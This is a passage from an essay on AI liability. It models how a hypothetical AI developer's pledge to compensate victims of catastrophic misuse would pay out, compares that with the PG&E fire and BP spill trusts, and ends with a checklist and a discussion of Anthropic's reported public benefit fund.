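Criminals use the developer's model to shut down payment systems and power grids. Kahn quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that AI executives privately expect something similar.

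The commitment has a face value of $37.5 billion but provides only $25.5 billion, which is $9.5 billion short of the $35 billion it needs to cover. This is because the attack also cuts the share price from $200 to $80, leaving the founders' shares worth $8 billion.

If the developer stays in business, its other $15 billion can fill this gap, and victims eventually recover everything. In that case, the developer pays $14.5 billion in total, bond investors lose $0.5 billion, the founders give up shares worth $8 billion and the other developers pay $12 billion.

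If the developer goes bankrupt, its shares become worthless and the commitment pays only $17.5 billion. If suppliers also have $60 billion of claims, victims get about $3.4 billion of the developer's remaining cash, for a total of $20.9 billion. They bear the other $14.1 billion of the loss.

Even without a bankruptcy, most of the money arrives slowly. A trustee who doesn't expect to have enough for everyone has to pay each victim the same fraction of their claim, or those who file early will use up the money. Only the escrow and the bond are available at first, so that fraction can't initially exceed about 16 cents on the dollar.

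Victims of fires started by PG&E's equipment in California settled for $13.5 billion in the company's bankruptcy, but half of it was in PG&E shares, so they had to wait for those to be turned into cash. In the summer of 2021, the victims' shares lost value because PG&E said it might have started another fire. They fell to as little as $4.16 billion, about $2.5 billion less than the settlement had promised in shares, according to BNN Bloomberg.

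The Fire Victim Trust received its shares in July and August 2020. It first sold some in January 2022, according to its *Letter from the Trustee* (2023), and sold the last in December 2023. Waiting helped the victims, because the final sale brought their total to more than $14 billion, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments* reports. But shares in an AI developer that had lost its customers might never recover.

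Victims of the fires, which burned between 2015 and 2018, received a first payment of 30 percent of their approved claims in March 2021, according to the Fire Victim Trust's *Pro Rata Announcement* (2021). The last payment was due in October 2026 and brought the total to 71.25 percent. The trust had awarded $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion, so the victims bore the difference. The invented commitment alone would cover about the same share, since $25.5 billion is 73 percent of $35 billion.

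The other developers could also be slow to pay. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, two of the other companies held responsible agreed to pay BP $1.065 billion and $4 billion, but only 13 and almost 18 months after the explosion, according to GAO. Those companies were settling a dispute over what they owed. The AI developers would have agreed on the amount beforehand, so their contract could require payment within, say, 60 days of the panel's decision.

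### A $1 trillion disaster

Suppose the model helps someone release a virus that does $1 trillion of harm. The commitment pays from the same sources in the same order, and its $25.5 billion covers 2.55 percent of the loss. If all the harm were deaths, valued at $10 million each as before, 100,000 people would have died, and the commitment would provide $255,000 per death.

Even 2.55 percent is optimistic, because claims this large would bankrupt the developer and make the founders' shares worthless, cutting the payment to $17.5 billion, or 1.75 percent. If the other developers were also in trouble and couldn't pay, victims would get only the $5.5 billion from the escrow and the bond, or 0.55 percent. The developer's remaining $15 billion would add at most 1.5 percentage points, and less after suppliers took their share.

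The escrow money could still arrive within weeks if banks and the panel were working, but it would run out almost immediately. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers would bear nearly all the loss.

### The same attack with five years of argument

Suppose the criminals behind the $35 billion attack used models from several companies, and the panel takes five years to decide that the developer's model was responsible. Disputes over blame can last that long. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent more than four years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and BP lost nearly $9 billion of market value on the day of the ruling, according to Associated Press (2014). A trust that held BP shares would have lost money because of that ruling.

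The $5 billion in escrow is still there after five years, but the other sources may have shrunk or disappeared. Suppose the bond's three-year term ended during the dispute and its contract didn't let the trustee keep the collateral, so the investors have taken back their $0.5 billion. Suppose also that the developer has lost customers, so its shares have fallen to $40 and the founders' pledge is worth $4 billion. Two of the other four developers have gone bankrupt, leaving $6 billion from the other two. The developer has also spent $3 billion a year more than it earned, so its unpledged $15 billion is gone.

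Victims now receive $15 billion, or 43 cents on the dollar, for an attack that the developer and its backers could have paid for in full at the start. If the escrow earned 4 percent a year, it would have gained another $1.1 billion, but victims would receive that money only if the contract allowed it. Running the trust also costs money. PG&E's victims' trust spent $96 million on administration in 2022, though it was processing tens of thousands of claims. Five years at that rate would cost $480 million, almost the value of the bond.

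Some of this money could go out before anyone knows which developer was responsible. If all five have similar contracts, the responsible developer has $5 billion in escrow and the others owe $3 billion each, so every developer owes at least $3 billion whoever is to blame. The panel could release $15 billion as soon as it found that a model from one of the five had caused the attack, and settle the rest later. That wouldn't help if the dispute was over whether AI was involved.

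American oil-spill law gives claimants another way around a delay. If a company rejects a claim or doesn't settle it within 90 days, the claimant can apply to a federal fund, as GAO explains. But when GAO was writing, the fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one spill.

### How much more the developer stands to lose

Only $13 billion of the $25.5 billion belongs to the developer and its founders. The rest comes from investors and other developers, so it gives the developer no direct reason to be careful.

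Even the $13 billion isn't all an additional loss, because victims might have taken some of the developer's money even without the commitment. The table shows what the developer and its founders would pay after the $35 billion attack, excluding the fall in the share price. The last column covers the case where the other developers can reclaim their $12 billion from the developer once it has paid the victims.

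| After the $35 billion attack | Without the commitment | With it | With it, if the other developers can reclaim their money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims win in court, and the developer can pay only its $20 billion in cash | $20 billion | $22.5 billion | $28 billion |
| Victims win in court, and the developer raises the rest by selling new shares | $35 billion | $22.5 billion | $34.5 billion |
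| Victims lose in court | Nothing | $13 billion | $25 billion |

If the developer can pay only from its cash, the commitment adds just $2.5 billion to the combined losses of the developer and its founders. The founders give up $8 billion of shares, but the developer keeps $5.5 billion that would otherwise have gone to victims.

The result in the second row is worse. After the attack, investors still value the developer at $80 billion, so it could probably have raised the missing $15 billion by selling new shares. The commitment would then save the developer and its founders $12.5 billion, which bond investors and the other developers would pay instead. With the commitment, a precaution that halved a 1 percent yearly chance of the attack would be worth $62.5 million a year less to the developer and its founders.

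The commitment does the most for safety when victims would have lost in court, because the developer then stands to lose $13 billion it would otherwise have kept. In that case, the same precaution saves the developer $65 million a year. Someone who mistook the $37.5 billion face value for the developer's own additional loss would put the saving at $187.5 million. Both amounts are far below the $1 billion cost of the precaution in the earlier examples.

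Letting the other developers reclaim their money would improve the incentive in all three cases. They could instead pay last, as Friedman proposes. In the first row, the developer would then use up its $15 billion before the others paid the final $6.5 billion. But victims might then have to wait for a bankruptcy court to establish that the developer had run out of money, so it is probably better for the others to pay first and reclaim the money later. Either approach reduces what the other developers expect to lose, so they would have less reason to monitor the developer.

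### A checklist for a real pledge

The example suggests ten questions to ask about any pledge before relying on its headline amount.

| Question | What went wrong in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Who pays for harm below the trigger? | The retailer got nothing from a $37.5 billion commitment after its $20 million breach |
| Does payment depend on legal liability? | Limits in customer contracts could have cut the $4 billion payment to less than $80 million |
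| Does money from other sources count towards reaching the next source? | The trustee and the bond's investors could disagree over whether a $5.3 billion outage had used up the escrow |
| Who refills the fund, and when? | One outage left only $1 billion in escrow |
| What will the assets be worth after a disaster? | The shares lost $12 billion, which left the commitment $9.5 billion short |
| How soon can victims spend the money? | After the $35 billion attack, only $5.5 billion was ready to pay out |
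| Do victims give up other claims when they accept a payment? | They needed the developer's other cash to recover the last $9.5 billion |
| Can the assets expire or disappear during a dispute? | Five years of argument cut the commitment from $25.5 billion to $15 billion |
| Whose money is it, and can they reclaim it from the developer? | Investors and other developers supplied $12.5 billion, which could leave the developer better off |
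| How large a disaster would it fail to cover? | The commitment covered at most 2.55 percent of the $1 trillion loss |

The question about giving up other claims comes from the BP spill. The claims facility offered quick payments of $5,000 to individuals and $25,000 to businesses that had already received emergency payments. Anyone who accepted gave up all further claims against BP, including for damage they hadn't yet discovered. A similar offer after an AI disaster would limit the developer's liability even if the commitment itself did not.

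Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the shares would be worth $75 billion, twice the face value of the invented commitment. After a 60 percent fall, they would still be worth $30 billion.

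But the fund is for philanthropy, such as helping workers whom AI displaces. The announcement mentions no payment triggered by harm, so the fund would owe nothing after any of the four events. Anthropic would own the fund outright, so victims would have no protection from the company's other creditors. The board would decide whether to add another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. Anthropic said it would publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The $75 billion could count as reliable cover for a catastrophe only if Anthropic moved the shares to an independent trustee and wrote a trigger for paying victims.
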